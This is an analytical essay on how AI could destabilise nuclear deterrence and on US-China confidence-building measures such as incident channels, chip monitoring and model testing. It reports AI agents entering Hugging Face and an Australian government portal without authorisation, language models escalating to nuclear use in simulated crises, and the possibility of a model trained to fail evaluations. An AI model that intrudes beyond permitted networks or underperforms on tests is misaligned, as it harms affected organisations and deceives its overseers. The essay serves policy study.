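In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. The screen showed only five missiles, far fewer than he expected in a real attack, and ground radar had not confirmed them.

That system did not learn from data as modern AI does, but Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses the case to explain what AI could change. A state that trusted an AI warning system completely might remove officers like Petrov, or keep officers who no longer questioned its warnings. The second problem is an example of automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine when one's own judgement would be better. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile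 crews trusted a system that had misidentified friendly aircraft, and shot the aircraft down. An AI that watches for nuclear attacks would also have almost no real attacks to learn from, so engineers would have to train it on simulated ones, and a rival might find ways to fool it.

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, and an AI system would detect almost any attack but also raises a false alarm once every 1,000 days. On ordinary days, about 1% of its alarms would be real. Officers who wrongly believed that false alarms came only once every 100,000 days would think an alarm had about a 50% chance of being real. In a crisis, when the chance of an attack on a given day might be 1 in 1,000, officers who knew the true false alarm rate would think an alarm had about a 50% chance of being real, while those who underestimated the rate would be about 99% sure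 it was.

Leaders who believe their AI warning system rarely errs may put nuclear forces on alert, or even launch them, because of a false alarm. A second sensor that works on a different principle could reveal the mistake, as ground radar did in 1983. A second AI trained on the same simulated attacks would be a much weaker check, because it might make the same error.

Horowitz expects the danger to change as a technology matures. At first people overestimate the technology and overuse it. Then accidents and disappointments damage its reputation while engineers keep improving it, so people trust it too little. He calls this second stage a trust gap. His example is Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred muzzle-loading rifles even after faster breech-loading ones had become reliable. With more experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do.

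Too little trust can also be dangerous. Leaders in the second stage might ignore an AI that correctly identified a warning as false. But slightly too much doubt about a missile-detection system could help protect against automation bias.

Horowitz offers his curve as a way of thinking about the problem and does not claim to have measured it. He notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a period of inflated expectations. One army could also be at different stages with different systems, trusting a chatbot's intelligence summaries too much and a good missile detector too little. To identify these errors, its commanders would have to compare what their officers expect of each system with how it performs in tests.

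### Fear that a rival's AI can destroy one's nuclear forces

Nuclear powers protect their ability to retaliate mainly by hiding some of their weapons on submarines and on launchers that move by road. AI could make these easier to find. Drones could watch continuously for mobile launchers, while software combined their pictures with other intelligence almost as it arrived. Seabed sensors could detect submarines passing through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy's research office has already used machine learning to try to outperform people at tracking tasks, in a project called Task Force Ocean.

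A government that believed a rival could use AI to find and destroy its missile launchers and submarines might put its forces on alert, let local commanders launch without further orders, or strike first in a crisis before it lost its weapons. However, Horowitz gives several reasons to doubt that AI alone would make such an attack possible. After finding a launcher, the attacker must send its location to a weapon, and the weapon must get there. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could move 10 kilometres if the missile took 15 minutes to arrive. Underwater drones have small batteries and communicate poorly through water. Watching even the British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters, would take a huge number of sensors.

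In the Perry World House volume, Fearon explains why he expects countermeasures to defeat a disarming attack. The attacker would have to destroy every submarine, launcher, bomber and hidden store of weapons at nearly the same moment. Suppose there were 54 such targets and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. It would destroy all of them only 58% of the time. With a 95% chance for each, it would succeed 6% of the time. No government could test the whole operation in advance, so even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate these chances.

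The defender could also make the task harder by adding decoys or moving submarines into large lakes where enemy submarine hunters cannot go. It could even hide nuclear weapons on the seabed or inside the rival's territory. These measures would also help against improved missile defences, since a bomb does not have to arrive by missile. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

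The calculation above assumes that each weapon's chance of survival is independent of the others, but a single cyberattack on the defender's command network might disable them all at once. Fearon replies that states already keep much of their nuclear equipment off outside networks and could isolate it further. The disruption would probably also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered.

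Fearon's argument is persuasive about what a well-prepared nuclear power could do, but some of his remedies would bring new dangers. A bomb hidden near a foreign port could cause a crisis if anyone found it, and a missile that needs no contact after launch cannot be called back. Countermeasures also take time to build, and Fearon concedes that AI might improve a first strike's odds of success until the other side adapted. He considers a planned attack unlikely even then, and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

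A state that fears a rival can find its submarines and launchers can test this by trying to find them itself. If its navy, using the best AI available, keeps losing track of its own submarines, a rival is unlikely to be tracking all of them. The test would not rule out a secret breakthrough, but the state could run it before a crisis and without the rival's help.

### Believing there is no time to think

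Armies want AI partly because it could help them act faster than their opponents. Horowitz describes how this speed could put pressure on nuclear decisions, even if AI played no part in launching the weapons. Leaders who expected to lose a conventional war within hours, or to die in its first attack, might decide they had no time to deliberate. They could adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land, or give lower-ranking commanders advance permission to fire.

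The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets that broadcast the order to fire. Experts disagree about exactly how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Today seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). But a person who has five minutes to approve a machine's recommendation has little control over the decision.

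AI could also give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and officers need 10 minutes to confirm the warning, which leaves leaders 20 minutes. If AI let the officers confirm it in two minutes, leaders would have 28. But if the rival's missiles also became twice as fast, leaders would have only 13.

Leaders who misjudge a crisis often believe they must decide whether to launch before the incoming missiles land. They could test this belief by asking what they would lose by waiting. If enough of their submarines would survive to retaliate the next day, they would lose very little, and launching on a false warning would cause a needless catastrophe. The choice is much harder for a government that doubts its submarines would survive, so overestimating a rival's ability to track them can lead it to believe wrongly that it has no time to wait.

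The prospect of rapid conventional defeat gives nuclear powers less reason to hurry than it seems. Horowitz notes that they already plan for wars that go badly, and that losing quickly would not necessarily weaken nuclear deterrence. The exception he mentions is a country that runs its nuclear and conventional forces through the same command system. Conventional attacks on that system could cut its leaders off from their nuclear weapons, so they would have good reason to worry about running out of time.

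### An intrusion that nobody ordered

When agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the attacker and the victim were both private companies in friendly countries, and nobody had ordered the attack. A similar intrusion between rivals would be much harder to interpret. For example, during a confrontation over Taiwan, several hundred AI agents running in the data centre at Horinger could enter the network of a company that ships fuel to American bases in the Pacific. American investigators might trace them to Chinese machines within a day, and the Chinese government might say that a company had lost control of an experiment.

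The denial would be weak evidence, because a guilty government would say the same. Investigators would also have reason to doubt it, because until recently, hundreds of intruders working together meant that a large organisation had planned and paid for the operation. In a crisis, the obvious suspect would be an army. AI agents make that inference less reliable, since a large, coordinated intrusion may now have no human planner.

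An analyst who doesn't allow for intrusions by runaway AI agents will overestimate the danger. Suppose the analyst initially put the chance that China was about to attack at 10%, and expected half of all attacks to come with an intrusion. If intrusions happened only 1% of the time when no attack was coming, detecting one would raise the chance of an attack to 85%. If runaway agents increased that 1% to 10%, the chance would rise only to 36%. These numbers are invented, but they show how accidents make intrusions weaker evidence of an attack. Accidents also make a real attack easier to pass off as unintended.

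The American government might respond by disabling the data centre or putting its forces on alert. That would be a miscalculation in response to an accident. Three things could reveal the error: the agents' targets make no military sense, Chinese ships and missiles are not moving, and the owner of the machines shuts them down and hands over the records. The shutdown and records would be the strongest evidence, but they depend on China's cooperation, perhaps through a channel for AI incidents like the one Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026.

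A third party could also deliberately mislead a state about who is attacking it. In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, Johnson (2021) describes "catalytic escalation", in which a group breaks into a state's nuclear command network while posing as someone else, and the state concludes that its main rival is preparing to attack. AI agents could make this easier by letting a small group run an operation that looks too large for anyone but a government.

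The danger of an intrusion also depends on the network it enters. Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised command networks are efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex networks that entangle different systems make inadvertent or accidental escalation more likely. An intruder who wants only to read a conventional army's messages might enter a system that also carries nuclear orders. The victim could not easily tell whether the intruder wanted to spy or to cut communication with its weapons, because both require the same access.

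The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* adds that such operations give states a reason to misrepresent the balance of power in a crisis. A state with access to a rival's command network would keep that access secret, just as it would hide a flaw it had found in the rival's air defences. The rival may then refuse to back down because it believes its weapons still work.

Fear of hidden intruders could also hold states back. Fearon observes that a commander who suspects an enemy is inside his systems will have less confidence in any complicated operation, including an attack. He thinks this doubt could be a mild force for peace if both sides have it. The doubt would not help keep the peace if one side's AI could clear its networks of intruders while disabling the other side's networks.

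### Why AI might make leaders more cautious

Horowitz thinks many warnings about AI and nuclear war assume that governments will act against their own interests. Armed forces want weapons that work, and they test important systems thoroughly. Leaders want to keep control over escalation, so they have little reason to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. When the US Air Force was developing its B-21 bomber, the general in charge of the nuclear bomber force said he wanted a crew on board, particularly for nuclear missions. AI might also prevent some of the mistakes people make when they are tired, angry or badly trained.

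In his view, how much risk a government takes with AI will depend mainly on its confidence in its second-strike capability. A state that is sure it can retaliate gains little from a faster but less reliable warning system, while one that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack may accept the unreliability. By this reasoning, the United States should be slow to automate nuclear decisions, while North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted. Autocrats have another motive to automate, because they may trust machines to carry out an order that their own soldiers might refuse.

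Russia is a difficult case for the theory. It has a large and varied nuclear arsenal, yet it has worked on Poseidon, an uncrewed vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's weaker conventional forces, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it means a state's confidence that it can retaliate is not enough to predict what it will do. He acknowledges that evidence on how armed forces are putting AI into nuclear systems is barely beginning to appear.

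If he is right, the four mistakes can reinforce one another. A government that wrongly believed a rival's AI could find its submarines would doubt that it could retaliate. It would then have more reason to automate its warning system and decide faster, and both changes would make a false alarm or a stray intrusion more dangerous. Convincing a rival that its submarines are safe could therefore do more to prevent reckless uses of AI than warning it about the technology's flaws.

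### War games on fear and overconfidence

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested whether fear of a new technology or confidence in it is more likely to lead to nuclear war. They ran a war game with 580 players at eleven sites, including American universities and military colleges and locations in Norway, Thailand and Argentina. The players formed 115 teams of four to six, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed country. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirs up an uprising in a disputed region and takes control of it. In the second, the neighbour invades and considers using nuclear weapons first.

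The researchers randomly gave some teams an "exploit", a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons for a time. They told some teams that they had a "vulnerability", meaning that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. Some teams had both, and some had neither. The two descriptions were almost identical, so any difference in how players treated the exploit and the vulnerability came from the players.

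| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons out of fear alone. Among players whose team had only a vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would still work.

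Confidence was more dangerous. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces or command network. Of these, 39 planned a cyberattack on the network, and 19 of those combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. Many players saw the exploit as a mild option because it was secret. Just over 30% of the teams that had no exploit wrote one into their plans anyway, which suggests that they already thought highly of cyber weapons.

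Vulnerability led some teams to give launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or make the launch automatic, so that they could still retaliate. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbour had done no more than successfully attack the command network. Under such an order, AI agents that nobody had sent could start a nuclear war by entering the wrong system.

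The game is the best available test of how overconfidence and fear compare, but it involved a cyber weapon rather than AI itself. The researchers deliberately made that weapon stronger than a real one is likely to be. The two countries were equally strong, and no opponent responded to the teams' moves. With 115 teams in four groups, 21% of a group is about six teams, so the difference between 21% and 11% could easily be chance. The contrast between teams with and without an exploit is more reliable because it appeared in several kinds of decision.

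### How people use advice from machines

There is less evidence about leaders who take advice from AI. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked people to monitor a system and gave some of them a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. In the results Horowitz quotes, people with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events the aid had not pointed out and followed its bad advice even when it contradicted other indicators that were always right.

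Horowitz and Lauren Kahn later ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that people who knew only a little about AI were especially likely to trust it too much. This suggests that a short briefing on AI could make a minister more confident without improving their judgement. But soldiers have also trusted technology too little. In a survey about a decade ago, those who call in air support preferred aircraft with pilots on board to drones, even when the two had identical capabilities.

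None of this research tested how a cabinet would use an AI adviser in a nuclear crisis. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls on governments to fund war games that do, and treats AI's influence on people making hard decisions as a research priority. The most useful design would give similar teams the same crisis and vary only the AI's advice, including whether it is wrong and how confident it sounds.

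### Crises played by language models

Researchers have more often had AI play the leaders. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of eight invented countries. Most of the models escalated, some began arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict them. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

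The newer games are more elaborate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident. Only the side whose action was replaced knew, so its opponent had to judge whether the escalation was deliberate, as a government would have to after an intrusion that nobody had ordered.

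Threats led to counter-escalation more often than they made the other side yield. Large-scale nuclear attacks were rare but occurred, and no model gave way or withdrew, though some reduced the violence. Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 lost all its games against the other models without a deadline but won 75% of those with one. One model was passive without a deadline but willing to launch a major nuclear attack when it faced defeat by a fixed time. This supports the worry about hurried decisions, at least for machines. But each model played only 12 games against the others, and every game ended with a winner, whereas real crises often end in compromise.

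Jensen and colleagues gave up some of that realism to get far more data. They wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 questions, and put each question to eight American and Chinese models five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten conventional force, to use conventional force, to threaten nuclear force, or to use nuclear force. The two nuclear options together made up from 8% of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM, both Chinese models. A model that chose at random would have picked a nuclear option 40% of the time, so all eight chose them less often than that.

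When asked the same question five times, the same model often gave different advice, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. An official who asked once and got a confident answer would not know that asking again might produce a different one. Asking several times would expose the inconsistency, but even identical answers could be wrong. Seven of the eight models chose the nuclear options most often when the country they were advising was North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the researchers added sentences describing a threat to the country's survival and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response.

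The models in these studies choose from a fixed list of options, and newer models may behave differently. A reply to Payne in War on the Rocks criticised sweeping and conflicting interpretations of his results, including the claim that AI will necessarily bring dangerous new ways to escalate. It found the study itself more careful than most of the headlines about it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is more sceptical of the whole field, and counts scores of similar projects and millions of dollars in grants. Its title makes a fair point about responsibility, but humans might start a nuclear war on an AI's advice.

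### What games can show about real leaders

A war game can show that changing one condition changes what people choose, and the players' explanations can suggest why. Schneider and colleagues could not have learned from history how leaders respond to a weapon that disables nuclear command, since no leader is known to have used one in a crisis. In the game, 21% of teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons, but such percentages do not carry over to real governments. The players had three hours and risked nothing, and only 16% said they had nuclear expertise. Real leaders know their families could die, and they answer to voters, generals or party rivals.

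Games between language models are even less informative about leaders, because no leader takes part. They are useful mainly as tests of the advice leaders might receive. In the Perry World House volume, Kreps hopes that AGI could forecast how a rival would interpret a military move, but warns that governments could compound their errors by treating its forecasts as neutral truth. The models tested so far are not ready to make such forecasts. In October 1962 Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba. An American president who had used the models in Payne's games to predict Khrushchev's next move might have concluded that Khrushchev would never back down, and ordered the air strike that some advisers wanted.

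## Choosing what to disclose, verify and notify

Rival governments could avoid many of these mistakes by telling each other more about their AI. But a government that opens its data centres to prove it is keeping an agreement may also show its rival which ones to bomb. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this trade-off is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

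### The trade-off between transparency and security

An arms agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but the same monitoring can help the other side plan an attack. Suppose China would break a limit on AI training unless inspectors had at least a 40% chance of catching it, and the United States would attack once it had a 50% chance of destroying the Chinese programme. If inspections just thorough enough to deter China gave the United States a 30% chance of success, the two countries could agree. If those inspections gave it a 60% chance, any inspections strict enough to stop cheating would also lead the United States to attack, and both countries would go on building.

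Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in the arms competition between the great powers before the Second World War, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991. By their count, these three cases make up almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq's fears had some basis. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's guards.

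Disclosing a list of large AI data centres would reveal little, because Epoch AI already publishes one. Disclosing which building trains the best model, where the copies are, or how a hacker could get in would be dangerous. Governments can ease the trade-off by designing inspections that reveal less, or by making their programmes harder to destroy, for example by storing copies elsewhere. Making programmes harder to destroy conflicts with part of Hendrycks and colleagues' plan for mutual assured AI malfunction, under which states would leave their data centres unfortified and accept inspections. Under Coe and Vaynman's theory, the worst case is a site that is both easy to destroy and well understood by the rival.

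### Which measure answers which question

A government worried about a rival's capability needs different information from one worried about the rival's intentions. The table matches each main proposal to the uncertainty it would reduce.

| Measure | Main uncertainty it reduces | What the rival could learn | Technically ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Intention: was this an attack? | Security flaws, what the AI can do | Yes |
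| Shared definitions | Intention | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Outside evaluation of models | Capability | The model's strengths and weaknesses | Yes for released models, partly for secret ones |
| Monitoring of chips and data centres | Capability | Which sites matter most | Yes for location, no for the work the chips do |
| Rules for autonomous systems | Intention | Very little | Yes for visible conduct |
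| Limits on particular weapons | Use | Where the weapons are and how they work | Yes for large platforms, no for software |

Only the last measure provides much information about how AI is used, and it works best for systems that are already recognizable as weapons. An American analyst could not tell from any of them whether an ordinary-looking server at Horinger is used by a bank or by the Chinese army.

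### Notifying a rival about an incident

The simplest confidence-building measure is to tell other states when one's own AI has done something it was not supposed to do. Governments have done this for nuclear accidents since 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had found radioactive dust on their shoes. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others at once of a nuclear accident whose effects could cross a border. The duty depends on the effects, so the state doesn't have to determine the cause first.

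In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which were staffed day and night and exchanged messages in fixed formats. An AI channel could use the same method with existing technology. The first message might give only the time of the incident, the networks the AI agents entered, the internet addresses they came from, whether the agents had been stopped, and whom to call.

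A notice can be useful even between governments that distrust each other, because it is most convincing if it arrives before the victim has detected anything. In the earlier example of AI agents breaking into an American fuel company, the chance that China was about to attack was 36% after the intrusion. Suppose an innocent Chinese government would send a prompt notice 80% of the time, and one preparing an attack would send a false notice 20% of the time. A notice would then reduce the chance of an attack to 12%.

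Under the same assumptions, silence would raise the chance of an attack to 69%. A channel can therefore make an innocent government look guilty if one of its companies has not noticed what its agents were doing. If Chinese companies usually took months to find such incidents, American officials should not treat silence as evidence.

States need shared definitions to know when they have to notify each other. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. The American and Chinese governments also use different terms for the technology. The White House calls it "super intelligence", which American officials shorten to SI, while the Chinese foreign ministry still calls it artificial intelligence. Many researchers use "superintelligence"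 to mean something far beyond present systems, so an official who took the American term literally could conclude that a channel for "SI incidents" did not yet cover any existing system.

### Rules for machines that meet at sea

In May 1967 Soviet warships twice scraped against the American destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan. Five years later the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Their ships had to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals when manoeuvring nearby, and not point guns or missile launchers at each other in mock attacks. Naval officers met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit the number of ships, and it needed no inspectors because the crews could see whether the other side was obeying.

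Horowitz and Scharre proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems in a 2021 CNAS report, *AI and International Stability*. Such an agreement might set a minimum distance between drones and crewed ships, require drones to broadcast that nobody is on board, and name an officer who can answer for each drone. It could also say what happens to a drone that the other side captures. In December 2016, a Chinese ship took an American underwater drone out of the water near the Philippines, close to the American ship that had launched it. China returned the drone five days later, after the two countries argued over whether China had removed a hazard to shipping or stolen American property.

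The older agreement relied on captains who could answer a radio and whom an admiral could discipline. A drone that comes too close might be following orders, misreading its sensors or responding to a fake signal, and the ship it approaches can't tell which. Officers would therefore need to keep records of what the drone detected and what its operators ordered, and be willing to show some of them afterwards. Rules about distance wouldn't help with software that enters a network, where neither side can see how close the other has come.

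The United States and China already have a place to discuss such rules. From 18 to 20 November 2026, their militaries met in Shanghai and reviewed how well each had followed their existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention autonomous systems. Adding them to the agenda would be easier than creating a new forum, since the officers who deal with collisions and near misses already attend.

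### Letting outsiders test a model

Any government can test a rival's open-weight models without permission, as CAISI does with Chinese ones, but it would need the rival's help to learn about an unreleased model. The model's owner could let foreign testers query it through a secure connection without handing over its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are competitors, tested each other's public models this way in 2025 and published the results.

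If one government tested another country's AI model, the model's owner would have a motive to mislead the tester. It could present a weaker version or train the model to fail at hacking, and a tester who saw only the model's answers might not notice. A score would also show how close the two countries are in capability. Exchanging test methods instead of results avoids most of these problems. If both countries used the same test for whether an agent stays inside its permitted network, each could run it at home without reporting how good its agents were at breaking out.

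This is roughly what the American government has proposed. Before the leaders' November meeting, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. In an opinion article for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Agreement on that would reduce accidents, but neither government would learn much about the other's secret or military models.

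### Monitoring chips and data centres

A server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a coded message and the chip's reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. It can't be in Beijing, since the round trip would take at least 45 milliseconds. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional software for checking a chip's location. The method works only if nobody has copied the secret key that identifies the chip. A chip that doesn't reply might be broken or switched off, so a failed check is only a reason to investigate further.

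Checking what the chips are doing is much harder. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model made by DeepMind, Yonadav Shavit describes one way to do it:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is training.
2. Inspectors collect the stored fingerprints from a random sample of chips.
3. The developer hands over a record of the training run, including the data and the settings.
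4. Inspectors repeat small parts of the run to check that the record really leads from one fingerprint to the next.

Inspectors can detect a secret training run by examining a small random sample of a country's chips. Suppose a country has 2 million chips and secretly uses 2,500 of them to train a forbidden model, about as many as DeepSeek is thought to have used for V4 Pro. Inspectors would need to examine about 1,840 randomly chosen chips for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 2,500. Larger, more worrying projects are easier to catch. If the secret run used 25,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine only about 180 for the same chance.

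The calculation assumes that inspectors have a complete list of chips. Smuggled chips would be missing from any list, and a government planning a secret run would naturally use them. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 and later returned, told a congressional hearing in December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). Chips abroad also matter. Before the United States tightened its rules, China was on course to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

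Shavit's scheme also needs chips that store fingerprints, and both governments would have to believe that nobody had tampered with them. That equipment does not exist at scale. Even if it did, it would show that someone had trained a large model but not whether an army meant to use it. Inspectors would also see the developer's data and methods unless they worked inside a sealed facility that released only a pass or fail result.

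China has already objected to location checks, the easier half of the idea. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for chips that report their location. A device that reassures Washington about a chip's location could look to Beijing like a way for an enemy to find the chip or switch it off. Chinese companies are also moving to Chinese chips. Anews reports that Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on its own chips, which an American location check would not cover.

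### What Hickey takes from the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 dealt with a similar problem, that of telling nuclear missiles from conventional ones. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whichever type of warhead they carried, so inspectors never had to find out what was inside a warhead. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

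One of the banned Soviet missiles, the SS-20, had a first stage that looked much like that of the SS-25, a longer-range missile that remained legal. American inspectors therefore monitored the gate of the factory at Votkinsk, where they could X-ray large containers leaving the plant without needing to inspect the workshops. The Soviet Union also agreed that, a few times a year, it would open the roofs of its SS-25 shelters within six hours of a request so that American satellites could photograph the inside. These measures gave the United States good evidence of compliance without a constant record of where every missile was.

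Hickey uses the treaty as a case study and makes four proposals for AI:

- **Red lines:** governments would say which military uses of AI they will not accept, such as handing over nuclear launch decisions.
- **Information sharing:** they would set up regular ways to explain what particular systems are for.
- **AI as an aid to transparency:** models would help to check whether a state is keeping its word.
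- **Limits on weapon platforms:** governments would restrict particular drones or missiles that AI makes more dangerous, and leave the models alone.

The fourth proposal follows the treaty most closely. Inspectors could count large autonomous aircraft at a factory gate much as they counted missiles, whatever software the aircraft ran. The proposal would not cover planning assistants and hacking agents, because they have no physical platform to count. States could start discussing red lines and sharing information at once, because this requires only a decision to talk. They could also use models to analyse evidence now, although each side would probably trust only its own model's conclusions.

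Unlike a violation of an AI agreement, a violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was hard to complete between inspections, because missiles take years to design and require factories to build. Even so, the treaty collapsed in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. China had never joined, and in 2017 an American admiral told Congress that about 95% of China's missile force would have violated the treaty.

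### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the White House and the State Department, and a diplomat responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese one. Afterwards the White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI. No second round followed under President Biden. The two statements suggest that this was because the Americans had come to talk about risks while the Chinese had come to talk about chips, and neither would let the other's subject become the main one.

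In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. It was easy to accept because neither wanted to give up that control, and it did not cover AI in early-warning systems or how much time a person should have to decide. Still, a Chinese leader had made a public commitment on military AI that a later American president of either party could cite.

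Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Shortly before the Washington summit, trade negotiators held what the Chinese commerce ministry called the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry apparently did not count the earlier talks in Geneva. Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, as UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports, and agreed on the need for a special channel for major AI incidents.

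At the summit, the two leaders agreed to set up the channel and to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported the White House's promise that the dialogue would meet by November in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. This went further than Geneva in that the governments had promised to do something specific, but they did not publish a definition of an incident or say who would answer a message. In mid-November, after Bessent had said either side should be able to send prompt warnings, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain what would happen after an alert.

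The leaders were supposed to settle such details in Shenzhen, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). They met there for about an hour on 19 November, and the next day Bessent said they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. In remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described the agreement as covering "any military decisions", but also as covering only the launch of a "major military operation". The first version would affect an AI that picks a single target, while the second would let a general approve an operation once and leave the rest to machines.

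VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries should keep AI under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report on the meeting. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. For now, the agreement rests on an American official's account of a conversation, which is weaker evidence of Chinese policy than the published statement of 2024.

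### Did the November dialogue take place?

UDN, a Taiwanese news outlet, reported that the two sides had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it under the same trade mechanism. It is unclear whether that meeting took place. By early December, neither government was known to have announced results from it or published rules for the incident channel. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen was a separate event, so its warm tone is not evidence that officials did the detailed work.

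The dialogue may have been delayed because the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips on 16 November, which the Chinese commerce ministry said violated understandings between Trump and Xi. But on 24 November China extended its pause on some mineral export controls, and the two leaders planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida. Governments sometimes hold technical talks without announcing them, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that the dialogue failed.

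### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government data portal without permission. The Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. The delay caused no military danger because Australia is an American ally and had no reason to expect an American attack. The same delay could be dangerous in a confrontation between the United States and China, because a crisis can begin and end in far less time (the Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days).

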